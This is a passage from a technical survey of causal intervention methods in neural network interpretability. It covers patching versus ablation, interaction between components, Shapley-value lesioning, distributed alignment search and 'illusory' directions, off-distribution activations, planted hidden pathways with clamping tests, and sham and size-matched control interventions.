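Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should study interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. They draw on epidemiology, where an interaction can be the main finding. In one study of stomach infections, for example, alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones. In GPT-2 small, the sign of the interaction largely follows the heads' known roles, with negative values for Name Mover Heads and positive values for the heads that feed them. Choosing very similar prompts would shrink the interaction but lose information. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the names, the four induction heads,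 which help detect the repetition, all drop out of the top 26 by NIE.

Interaction is therefore a useful warning that a component's effect depends on context, but it does not identify what the component depends on. Four backup heads that resemble Name Mover Heads have negative interactions, which suggests redundancy, but ablating the Name Mover Heads changed the effects of three of them by at most 0.02. Another backup head, 10.2, had almost no interaction, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after this ablation. Head 11.2 went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. The researchers could find these relationships only by resetting the groups together. They also knew the heads' roles in advance, which made the pattern of signs much easier to interpret than it would be in an unfamiliar model.

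Tests on artificial networks can miss the problem. In 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input the researchers tested. A method that performs well on such networks may still fail on a trained model.

### Disagreement without interaction

Patching and ablation can also disagree in a network with no interaction at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a network whose components simply add up. Component $i$ has the value $\alpha_i(x)$ on input $x$ and contributes $\beta_i\alpha_i(x)$ to a score, and the sign of the score is the network's decision. Take a donor input $x_A$ with a positive score and a receiver input $x_B$ with a negative one. On the receiver, the two interventions change the score by

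$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)] \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its value differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends only on its value on the receiver input. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

Suppose there are two components with $\beta_i = 1$, each equal to 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching either component alone into the receiver gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which flips the decision. Ablating either one alone gives $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, so the decision stays the same.

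In the opposite case, a component has the same large value on both inputs. Patching it changes nothing, but setting it to zero can flip the decision. The constant $b$ behaved this way in the earlier example of a network that needs a fixed value.

Khemais attributes the first case to redundancy. A simpler explanation seems to be that the patch moves the component by 1.5 and the ablation by only 0.5. Writing the donor's value into the component in both tests would make them the same intervention, and the disagreement would disappear. A researcher who finds that a head passes a patching test but fails an ablation test should therefore compare the sizes and directions of the two changes before concluding that the network contains a backup.

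The theorem concerns weight edits that delete a direction from a component's entire output. Khemais proves that, for a single component, such an edit gives the same result as removing the direction from the component's activation and recomputing the later layers, so the theorem also applies to zero resets. The theorem is exact only if the components' contributions add up. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, the additive model predicted ablation effects less accurately as interaction between components grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations.

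### Sudden loss and lasting loss

Neuroscientists have long had to separate a lesion's own effect from the response of the rest of the brain. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recount an example from Otchy and colleagues (2015). Silencing a region involved in song disrupts a zebra finch's singing at once, but birds with a permanent lesion to the same region recover their song. Sudden silencing disrupts singing because it upsets the circuits that normally receive the region's output. An immediate loss of song therefore does not show that the birds store or produce the skill in the silenced region.

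A reset resembles the sudden silencing because it leaves all the weights unchanged, so later layers receive an input that training did not prepare them for and cannot adapt to it. Self-repair differs from the birds' recovery because it takes place within a single run and involves no learning. Removing the component and training the network again is a closer equivalent. Resetting a component and retraining without it can give very different results. In the networks with short-term plasticity, for example, freezing the connection scaling did far more damage than training without plasticity.

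A network that recovers after retraining may have learned a new way to do the task. Recovery therefore shows that the task does not require the component, but the original network may still have used it.

A second neuroscience experiment shows how resetting two components can reveal a network's organisation when resetting one does not. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity in both halves of a frontal motor area predicts what it will do. Each half might hold the plan on its own, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. Hu and colleagues describe how Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced either one half or both. After they silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to its usual pattern, but after they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period.

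The results suggest that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. If the halves worked independently, a silenced half could not have recovered its plan, and if each needed the other, silencing one would have made both lose the plan. This arrangement resembles the OR network, with an added connection through which one component can repair the other. Silencing only one half would have shown that the plan survives, but not where it is maintained.

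### Resetting several components together

Joint resets are the most direct way to fix the problems that single resets leave. Resetting A and B together shows that the OR network depends on them, and resetting the Name Mover Heads first reveals heads like 10.2.

A group's role can also change with the state of the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads with their outputs on three-name sentences. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered it by about 4.75. The other 118 heads account for the gap. Replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so in that case they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. A single score for these 118 heads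 could not express both effects.

There are too many combinations of heads to test them all. Testing 144 heads one at a time takes 144 runs per sentence, and testing every pair takes another 10,296. The number of possible sets of heads is about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

Multi-site lesioning deals with this by sampling. It estimates each component's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. Imagine starting with every component ablated and restoring them one by one in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average improvement when its turn comes:

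$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

$N$ is the number of components, $S$ is the set restored before component $i$, and $v$ is the network's performance with only the components in that set intact. In practice, researchers average over a sample of orders. With 1,000 orders and 144 heads, this still takes about 144,000 runs for each sentence.

One experiment compared multi-site lesioning with single lesions in a tiny network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 made almost no difference, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Under multi-site lesioning, neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the network, and a connection into it from another neuron had a negative value. The neuron's connection to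 itself probably counteracts this harmful input, so cutting only the self-connection leaves the input unopposed, while removing the whole neuron removes both.

One limit of Shapley values as evidence about organisation is that they do not distinguish redundancy from dependence. The first component restored accounts for the full one-point gain in the OR network, and the second does in the AND network. Since A is first in half of the orders and second in the other half, its value is 0.5 in both networks. Telling redundancy from dependence requires measuring the interaction between A and B, so a study needs to report the effects of resetting each alone and both together.

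The second limit is that, on average, about half of the components are missing when a component's effect is measured. A Shapley value therefore averages over many badly damaged versions of the network, in which the remaining components may receive inputs far outside their natural distribution. This is appropriate for studying robustness to damage, but for a claim about how the intact network works, a few joint resets of components that plausibly share a function are usually better evidence and require far less compute.

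## Pathways that only the intervention activates

Premise 3 is that the effect of a reset reaches the output through pathways that ordinary inputs use. This premise can fail if the reset puts the network in a state that no input produces, because that state may activate a dormant pathway.

### Natural values in an unnatural combination

Take a network with two components, $a$ and $c$, which always hold the same value $s$. This value is +1 or −1, equally often, and the network answers by the sign of

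$$y = c - 4\max(0,\ |a - c| - 0.5)$$

Because $a$ equals $c$ on every ordinary input, the second term is always zero and $y = c$. Component $a$ makes no difference to ordinary answers, but resetting it does:

| Reset | $y$ when $s = +1$ | $y$ when $s = -1$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| $a$ to its mean, 0 | −1 | −3 | 50% |
| $a$ from a random other input | 1 or −5 | −1 or −7 | 75% |
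| $a$ fixed at +1 | 1 | −7 | 100% |
| $c$ to its mean, 0 | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| $c$ from a random other input | 1 or −7 | −1 or −5 | 75% |

The mean reset gives $a$ a value it never has on ordinary inputs. Resampling gives $a$ only values that occur on ordinary inputs, but half of the time the new value differs from $c$, a combination that no input produces. The second term then becomes active and makes the output negative, which is wrong whenever $s$ is +1.

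Each of the two resets gives exactly the same accuracy when applied to $a$ as when applied to $c$, although only $c$ carries the answer. Fixing $a$ at +1 erases all the information in $a$ but leaves every answer correct, so lost information cannot explain the drops in accuracy.

Patching can be just as misleading. Copying $a$ from a run with $s = -1$ into a run with $s = +1$ changes $y$ from 1 to −5, so the network switches to the other run's answer, as it would if $a$ carried that answer. Patching in the opposite direction gives $y = -7$, so the answer stays negative. A researcher who tried only the first direction would have no reason to doubt that $a$ carries the answer.

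### Searching for a direction by its effect

The risk grows when researchers search for the component to reset. Single neurons in language models often play several roles, so researchers increasingly look for directions in activation space instead. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains a map that finds such directions. It starts from a hypothesis in the form of a small program with named variables. For the Mary-and-John task, one variable might record whether the right name comes first or second. The search then goes like this:

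1. Multiply the layer's activation vector $h$ by a matrix $W$, usually a rotation, and assign some of the resulting coordinates to the variable.
2. Run the network on a target input and a source input. Replace those coordinates in the target run with their values from the source run, and convert the result back into an activation.
3. Let the later layers compute from this activation. Compare their output with the program's answer when its variable takes the source value.
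4. Adjust $W$ by gradient descent to make the program's answer more likely, without changing the network's own weights.
5. On new pairs of inputs, measure how often the network gives the program's answer. This is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the swap in step 2 as

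$$\hat h = W^{-1}\left[(I - D)\,W h_{target} + D\,W h_{source}\right]$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ has ones on its diagonal for the variable's coordinates and zeros everywhere else.

Step 4 scores a direction only by its effect on the output, so gradient descent will favour a dormant pathway over the network's own mechanism if the dormant pathway gives the desired answer more easily. Restricting $W$ to a linear map limits the search, whereas sufficiently flexible nonlinear maps can, under certain assumptions, align any network with any algorithm.

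### A disconnected part and a dormant part

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a direction can pass a patching test without carrying the signal. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the projections onto it of the activations from inputs $A$ and $B$. Patching from $A$ into $B$ along $v$ gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

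For this to change the answer as predicted, the two inputs must differ along $v$, and movement along $v$ must be able to affect the output. One would expect a direction with both properties to carry the relevant information. However, it can get each property from a different part:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(v_{disconnected} + v_{dormant})$$

The disconnected part differs between the inputs, but no later layer reads it. The dormant part can steer the output, but it has the same value for both inputs. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the projections onto the disconnected part, then $p_A - p_B = (d_A - d_B)/\sqrt 2$, and the patched activation is

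$$h_B' = h_B + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_A - d_B)(v_{disconnected} + v_{dormant})$$

The difference in the disconnected part sets the size of the change. The patch also applies this change along the dormant part, and this produces the effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero, so the input normally affects the output only through $h_3$. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for an input of 5, but $h_3$ is still 1 and $h_2$ has a value that no input produces.

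MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden values, which reach the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs. At least 2,304 independent directions among the hidden values therefore have no effect on the rest of the model. The layer also reads the residual stream, so its hidden values can vary with information that one attention head is sending to another, even if the layer plays no part in the transfer. Makelov and colleagues argue that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components is likely to contain an illusory direction.

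They used DAS to find one on the Mary-and-John task. A single direction in an MLP layer appeared to encode the position of the names, even though that layer has a negligible role in Wang and colleagues' circuit. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments on the mechanism supported that one. They therefore accept that patching a direction can work, but they want evidence beyond the patch's effect on the output.

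The argument also applies to fact editing, which commonly changes an MLP layer's weights by a *rank-1* edit, the product of two vectors. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction implies an approximately equivalent edit. Such an edit can work by creating a route through the layer, whether or not the layer stored the fact. This would explain why other researchers had found that edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

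### The objection that nothing here is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and the test for it. Makelov and colleagues split a direction into a part that the next matrix maps to zero and a remainder that affects the matrix's output. They count the direction as illusory if patching along the remainder alone has much less effect than patching along the whole direction.

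Wu and colleagues apply this test to $h_3$, the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which both sides agree carries the signal in the copying network. The part of it that doesn't affect the output is $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and the remainder is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 along the whole direction gives 5, but patching along the remainder gives only 1.8. This removes 80% of the effect, so the test wrongly rejects $h_3$.

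This result depends on whether one rescales the remainder to length 1, as Wu and colleagues mention the original code did. After rescaling, patching along the remainder of $h_3$ gives 5, the full effect, which contradicts their claim that rescaling would make $h_3$ look even more illusory. But the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ also gives 5 after rescaling, because its remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and $h_3$ keeps only 20%. Neither version of the test can identify the genuine direction in this network. The test may do better on a real MLP layer, which writes to hundreds of dimensions, so the remainders of different directions need not point the same way.

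Wu and colleagues also argue that the supposedly illusory direction is a fact about how the network represents its input. If $p = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $q = (h_1 - h_2)/\sqrt 2$, then the output is

$$y = \sqrt 2\,p - \sqrt 2\,q + h_3 = x - x + x$$

On this description, the patched direction $p$ carries a copy of $x$, and $q$ cancels it. Patching $p$ alone replaces one copy and gives $x' - x + x = x'$. Makelov and colleagues recognise the same cancellation, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer would represent a variable this way.

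Under either description, $p$ equals $q$ on every ordinary input, and the patch makes them differ. The patch shows what the network can do but not how it produces ordinary outputs, so the original example still shows that a successful patch isn't enough to infer the network's normal organisation. The reply does establish that a direction can be genuine even when a large part of it has no effect on the next matrix's output.

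The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the example. Wu and colleagues point out that the directions found in MLP layers had an interchange intervention accuracy of at most 4.2%, on a task where GPT-2 scores 91.6%. Their own DAS work on a larger model, Alpaca, reached about 85%. They interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far the logit difference fell, which can fall a long way without changing which name the model ranks higher. A researcher who required high accuracy would not have accepted these directions, but one who reported only logit differences, as most patching studies do, might have.

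### Measuring departure from the natural distribution

Grant and colleagues asked how often interventions create internal states outside the natural distribution, and they argue mathematically that this is hard to avoid. Swapping coordinates between natural states is guaranteed to produce natural states only if the distribution contains every combination of its coordinates' values. The components $a$ and $c$ fail this condition because only two of their four combinations occur.

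The same thing happens when the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, one state may be at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes contain every such combination of their points. Activations that vary together do not fill such a box.

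They then measured three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. A *sparse autoencoder* rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned features, and researchers substitute the rebuilt version for the original. The third method was a version of DAS. For each, they compared the natural and altered activations by the *earth mover's distance*:

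$$EMD = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - \hat h_j \rVert$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the total that moves between natural point $h_i$ and altered point $\hat h_j$. The distance is the least average movement that would turn one set of points into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than in a comparison between natural activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not invalidate the methods or their earlier findings, because leaving the natural distribution is not always a problem.

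### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure *harmless* to many claims if the later computation ignores it. For a later computation $\psi$ and a set $X$ of natural states, they define the *behavioural null-space* as the changes that never alter the result:

$$\mathcal N(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

Changing $h_1$ in the copying network is harmless in this sense because the network never uses it. A less obvious case is a network that uses only the sign of a value $b$. Suppose $b$ is 1 when another value is low and 3 when that value is high. Setting $b = 1$ in a run where the other value is high creates a combination that no input produces, but the output stays the same because $b$ is still positive.

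A departure is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway or sets up a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. Whether a departure is harmless or pernicious depends on the claim being tested. For example, a change that alters an intermediate layer but not the output is harmless to a claim about the output, but not to a claim about that layer.

Their main example of a pernicious departure is a network with four inputs and three hidden units. A unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and a positive sum over the three units means class A. Each class has two natural states:

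| Class | Natural states | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| B | $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 and 0 |

The third unit computes $\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is zero for all four natural states. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first class-B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The third unit then outputs 0.5 and the other two output 0, so the network's "A" output comes entirely from a unit that no natural state activates.

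Adding the same difference to the second class-B state also produces the answer "A", but through a different unit. The first unit outputs 0.25 and the others output 0, as they do for the first natural class-A state. Both altered states are about 0.87 from their nearest natural state, so distance cannot be used to tell which of the two successes used the hidden unit.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the altered state to the nearest point in the region between the natural class-A states. The network no longer answers "A", which they take to confirm that the hidden unit was responsible. But both altered states move to the same point, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, where all three units are inactive. The check therefore removes the "A" answer in both cases, including the one where ordinary activity produced it. The point is an average of two natural states, and no input produces it either.

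The second kind of pernicious departure is a *dormant behavioural change*. Grant and colleagues add a context signal and a third answer, C, to the same network. With the first altered state, the network answers "A" when the context signal is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. On natural states, it answers "C" only when the signal exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only weak context signals would see the expected answer every time. Testing all contexts is infeasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and repeating the intervention in several contexts.

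### Training interventions to stay close to natural states

One remedy is to make DAS look for directions whose swaps produce natural-looking activations. The *Counterfactual Latent* (CL) loss, from earlier work by Grant, does this with a target vector for each intervention. If a swap should give one variable the value $u$ while another keeps the value $w$, the target $h_{CL}$ is the average activation over natural inputs that have both values. The loss penalises distance from the target and rewards pointing in the same direction:

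$$L_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

Grant and colleagues added this loss, with a small weight, to the usual DAS objective in a 7-billion-parameter model. The altered activations moved closer to the natural ones, and interchange intervention accuracy did not fall.

The paper also introduces a modified loss that compares only the directions assigned to the program's variables, one variable at a time, and can replace the usual objective altogether. The test used artificial activations with ten classes arranged in a 2 × 5 grid and 16 coordinates of pure noise. Along the two meaningful coordinates, the earth mover's distance was 0.032 with ordinary DAS and 0.007 with the modified loss, while accuracy was above 99% with both.

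The modified loss also transferred better to new classes. The researchers trained a separate classifier on a closely spaced group of classes and a widely spaced group, found directions for one group, and tested them on the other. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance during training predicted lower accuracy on the other group and accounted for 73% of the variation. But the runs used three combinations of losses, so some of this relationship may reflect other differences between the losses.

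As Grant and colleagues acknowledge, their modified loss has so far worked only in simple settings, and reducing the size of a departure does not rule out an active hidden pathway. In the network with $a$ and $c$, for example, if the hypothesis treats them as separate variables, the original loss has no target for $a = -1$ and $c = +1$, because no natural input has both values. The modified loss can take a separate target for each variable, and would then not penalise this combination, since −1 is natural for $a$ and +1 for $c$.

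Both versions also need natural examples labelled with the program's variables. The existing data for the 7-billion-parameter model contained few suitable examples, so the researchers had to generate them.

### Pathways planted on purpose

In a trained model, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions used a pathway that ordinary inputs do not activate. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by adding such pathways themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. One task was subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The keys near the cabinet" with "are". The other was choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

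Each planted unit reads the normalised input $\tilde x$ of a later MLP layer along a direction $u$ and outputs

$$g = \max(0,\ u^\top \tilde x - b)$$

Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u^\top \tilde x$ on any of their prompts, so the unit does not activate on any of them. An intervention can still push the layer's input past the threshold. They then switch the planted units off and repeat the intervention. If the model gave the predicted answer before but no longer does, the original result was a *wrong-mechanism success*.

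They used this label to test whether the distance between an altered activation and natural ones can identify such successes. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right-mechanism one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in all four models.

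A score below 0.5 means that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. These low scores cover only successful interventions. When the researchers included failed interventions and looked for cases where planted pathways supplied more than half of the decision, the same two measures scored between 0.53 and 0.80 on the gender task. Large departures from natural activations do activate more hidden pathways, but that doesn't help a researcher judge whether a particular success is genuine.

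### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen propose testing the later layers instead. For every MLP neuron after the intervention, they record its range in natural runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They repeat the intervention while *clamping* each neuron, which means moving any value outside this range to the nearest end of it. They do this layer by layer, so later layers receive the clamped values. If $LD$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $LD_{clamp}$ is the value with clamping, the *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* is

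$$HPC = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{clamp})\big)}{\mathrm{median}\,|LD_{natural}|}$$

A score of 1 means that the decision lost as much support as a typical natural decision has in total.

The test works on the network with $a$ and $c$ if we treat the second term as a unit whose natural range contains only zero. Copying $a = -1$ into a run with $s = +1$ gives $y = -5$. Clamping the unit to zero gives $y = 1$, which restores the original answer and makes the score 6. Copying $c = -1$ instead gives $y = -7$, or $y = -1$ with clamping. The score is again 6, but the answer stays changed, as it should, because $c$ carries the answer. Since the score measures how much support came from unusual activity, whether the changed answer survives clamping is also worth checking.

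The planted pathways came in four types. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four models and two tasks, counting successful interventions only:

| What the planted units drive | Distance from the nearby natural surface | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units that write to the output | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
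| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping does well on the first three types, but these types favour it by design, because each pushes individual neurons outside their natural ranges. For new silent units, clamping nearly switches the pathway off, which is the operation Liu and Chen use to define a wrong-mechanism success. They therefore treat these results as a sanity check.

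The fourth type is a harder test, in which each neuron stays within its natural range and only the combination is unnatural, as with resampled values of $a$. Clamping scored at most 0.70 on this type in the three larger models. Moving each layer's activity towards similar natural activity before clamping raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen. On the gender task, the combined method still scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2.

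Experiments with the planted pathways also confirmed the worry about searching for directions. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task in models with pathways of the first three types, those pathways supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes. The agreement task was less vulnerable, particularly in GPT-2, where the pathways supplied most of the decision in at most 7% of successes.

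They then prevented DAS from using the 32 main directions of variation in the activations or the direction it had found in the unmodified model. In GPT-2, this restricted search still succeeded on 12–26% of the gender examples, and every success depended mainly on planted pathways.

Penalising unnatural activity in the later layers helped the unrestricted search. In GPT-2, it reduced the share of gender successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. This penalty addresses the problem more directly than the CL loss, which applies only to the altered activation itself. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, where 92–100% of the remaining gender successes still relied mainly on planted pathways.

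### What unmodified models show

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the four models without planted units. In GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen, at most 0.8% of successful interventions scored above 1 with ordinary patching, mean-difference patching or DAS.

Even restricted searches found no such cases in GPT-2 or Pythia. When the search in Pythia-6.9B excluded only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction, it produced 2,232 successes, none of which scored above 1. The model probably spreads the relevant information over many directions, so the search found another genuine one. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that surprising directions can reflect real structure.

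Qwen was the exception. On subject–verb agreement, with one or four main directions excluded, about 30% of the restricted search's successes scored above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155). All of these came from interventions at the last token, which pushed neurons that are active on ordinary inputs beyond their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes. Clamping can itself trigger self-repair in later layers, so the score may misstate how much a decision depended on the unusual activity.

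In models with planted pathways, a score above 1 detected 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unnatural. The 0.8% figure therefore gives almost no information about pathways activated by unnatural combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention. In the two largest models, it covers only about half of the later layers.

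All these results come from a single preprint, and planted pathways may differ from any that form during training. Some of the numbers are also unstable. When the researchers repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics card, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 successes to 66 of 853.

The low figures also don't settle the dispute over illusory directions in MLP layers, because Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues had already argued that illusions are less likely there. A direct test would apply the same clamping to directions that DAS finds among an MLP layer's hidden values.

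## Control interventions and what each one rules out

Researchers use control interventions to test the reset itself, repeating the procedure with one part removed and measuring how much of the effect remains. For example, clamping the later layers shows how much of an effect depends on unusual activity there. A study usually needs several controls because each rules out only some of the rival explanations.

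### Changing nothing

In a *sham reset*, the researcher runs the full procedure but writes back the component's own value. The output should match the untouched network's output. If it differs, the software has changed something by accident, for example by storing the activation at lower numerical precision.

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, built shams into every measurement. The experiment tested whether the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents "next" and "previous" in a form that carries over from numbers to letters. Shan recorded an activation when the model had to give the number before 3, and subtracted the activation for the number after 3. Adding this difference while the model was finding the letter after "i" should move its answer from "j" towards "h". Each cell of the experiment (one input, direction of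 transfer and layer) contained 38 interventions:

- one with the real difference
- one with the difference for a wrong pair of operations, scaled to the same length
- 32 with random directions of the same length
- four that changed nothing, such as adding zero or writing back a saved copy of the activation

All 1,344 no-change interventions had an effect of exactly zero, so the patching code was not producing the result.

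A sham intervention writes a head's own value back, so it cannot show how a network responds to an unfamiliar value. It also misses some programming errors, such as overwriting the wrong head, because writing that head's own value back changes nothing either.

When a system behaves randomly, a sham can have a real effect that the researcher needs to subtract. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether language models can repair the failures of AI agents on simulated office tasks. The researchers restored the environment to its state before a chosen step, substituted the model's proposed action and let the same agent continue five times. The sham procedure was the same, except that they replayed the agent's original action.

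Failed runs restarted at a random step with the agent's own action succeeded 27.7% of the time, so a useless correction could appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures. After subtracting the placebo success rate, the effect of these restarts was −0.6 percentage points. The best model's corrections succeeded 55.8% of the time, 51.3 percentage points more often than their placebos.

The placebo has to start from the same step as the correction. On one task, replaying the agent's own action succeeded in three of five runs from step 42, but in only one of five from step 43. One model's correction at step 42 failed in all five runs. Compared with the placebo's three successes, this suggests the correction may have done harm rather than just failed to help, but five runs of each are too few to be sure. The same design suits tests that clear an agent's memory. The control run stops the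 agent, restores its own memory unchanged and lets it continue.

### A change of the same size

A reset may do no more damage than any other change of the same size at the same point in the network. Kousar and Zia tested this in MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers, which process the image patches in sequence and select what to store based on the input. Resetting a block's output $x$ to its mean $\bar x$ adds the change $\Delta = \bar x - x$. For the *size-matched null*, they instead added $\Pi\Delta$, where $\Pi$ shuffles the entries of the vector. This change enters at the same place and has the same length as $\Delta$, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

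They ran every intervention on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and used ten shuffles for each block. These are four of the 12 blocks in the smallest model, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Block | Mean reset | Shuffled change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2B1 (Mamba) | 0.084 | 0.107 | −0.023 |
| L2B4 (attention) | 1.132 | 1.295 | −0.163 |
| L2B5 (attention) | 0.582 | 0.618 | −0.036 |
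| L3B3 (attention) | 0.232 | 0.042 | +0.190 |

An ordinary ablation study would rank L2B4 as the most important block, but a shuffled reset of the same size does at least as much damage there. L3B3 was the only block where the real reset did significantly more damage than the shuffled one. The 90% interval for the average difference across all blocks was −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside the ±0.10 margin that Kousar and Zia had set for treating the two resets as equivalent.

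A shuffle control needs more than one shuffle. In the largest MambaVision model, three blocks showed apparent differences of 0.12 to 0.14 points with a single shuffle, but these shrank to between 0.00 and 0.09 with ten.

Matching a control to a reset is harder when the reset covers several blocks. Resetting all six attention blocks together lowered the score by 20.6 points, almost seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffling each block's change independently lowered it by only 4.2 points. However, the real changes add up because they partly point in the same direction, and independent shuffles remove this alignment. Using the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage of the network preserves the alignment, and lowered the score by 7.8 points. The remaining 12.8-point difference between this control and the real reset is good evidence that the attention blocks jointly supply something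 that the single resets could not detect.

Alignment explained more of the damage for pairs of blocks. Kousar and Zia tested the four attention pairs for which the damage from a joint reset most exceeded the sum of the damage from single resets. Independent shuffles reproduced almost none of this extra damage, while a shared shuffle reproduced most of it. Only one pair still showed significantly more extra damage under the real reset than under the shared shuffle.

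### A worked example with twenty draws

The following numbers are invented. A researcher resets one attention head to its mean, and the logit difference falls by 0.80. A sham reset has an effect of 0.00. The researcher then adds 20 random changes of the same size at the same place, which lower the logit difference by these amounts:

0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.27, 0.28, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.39, 0.40, 0.42, 0.45, 0.48, 0.52, 0.61, 0.88

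Their average is 0.35, so the raw effect of 0.80 exceeds the null by $0.80 - 0.35 = 0.45$. On this measure, an arbitrary change of the same size accounts for 44% of the raw effect.

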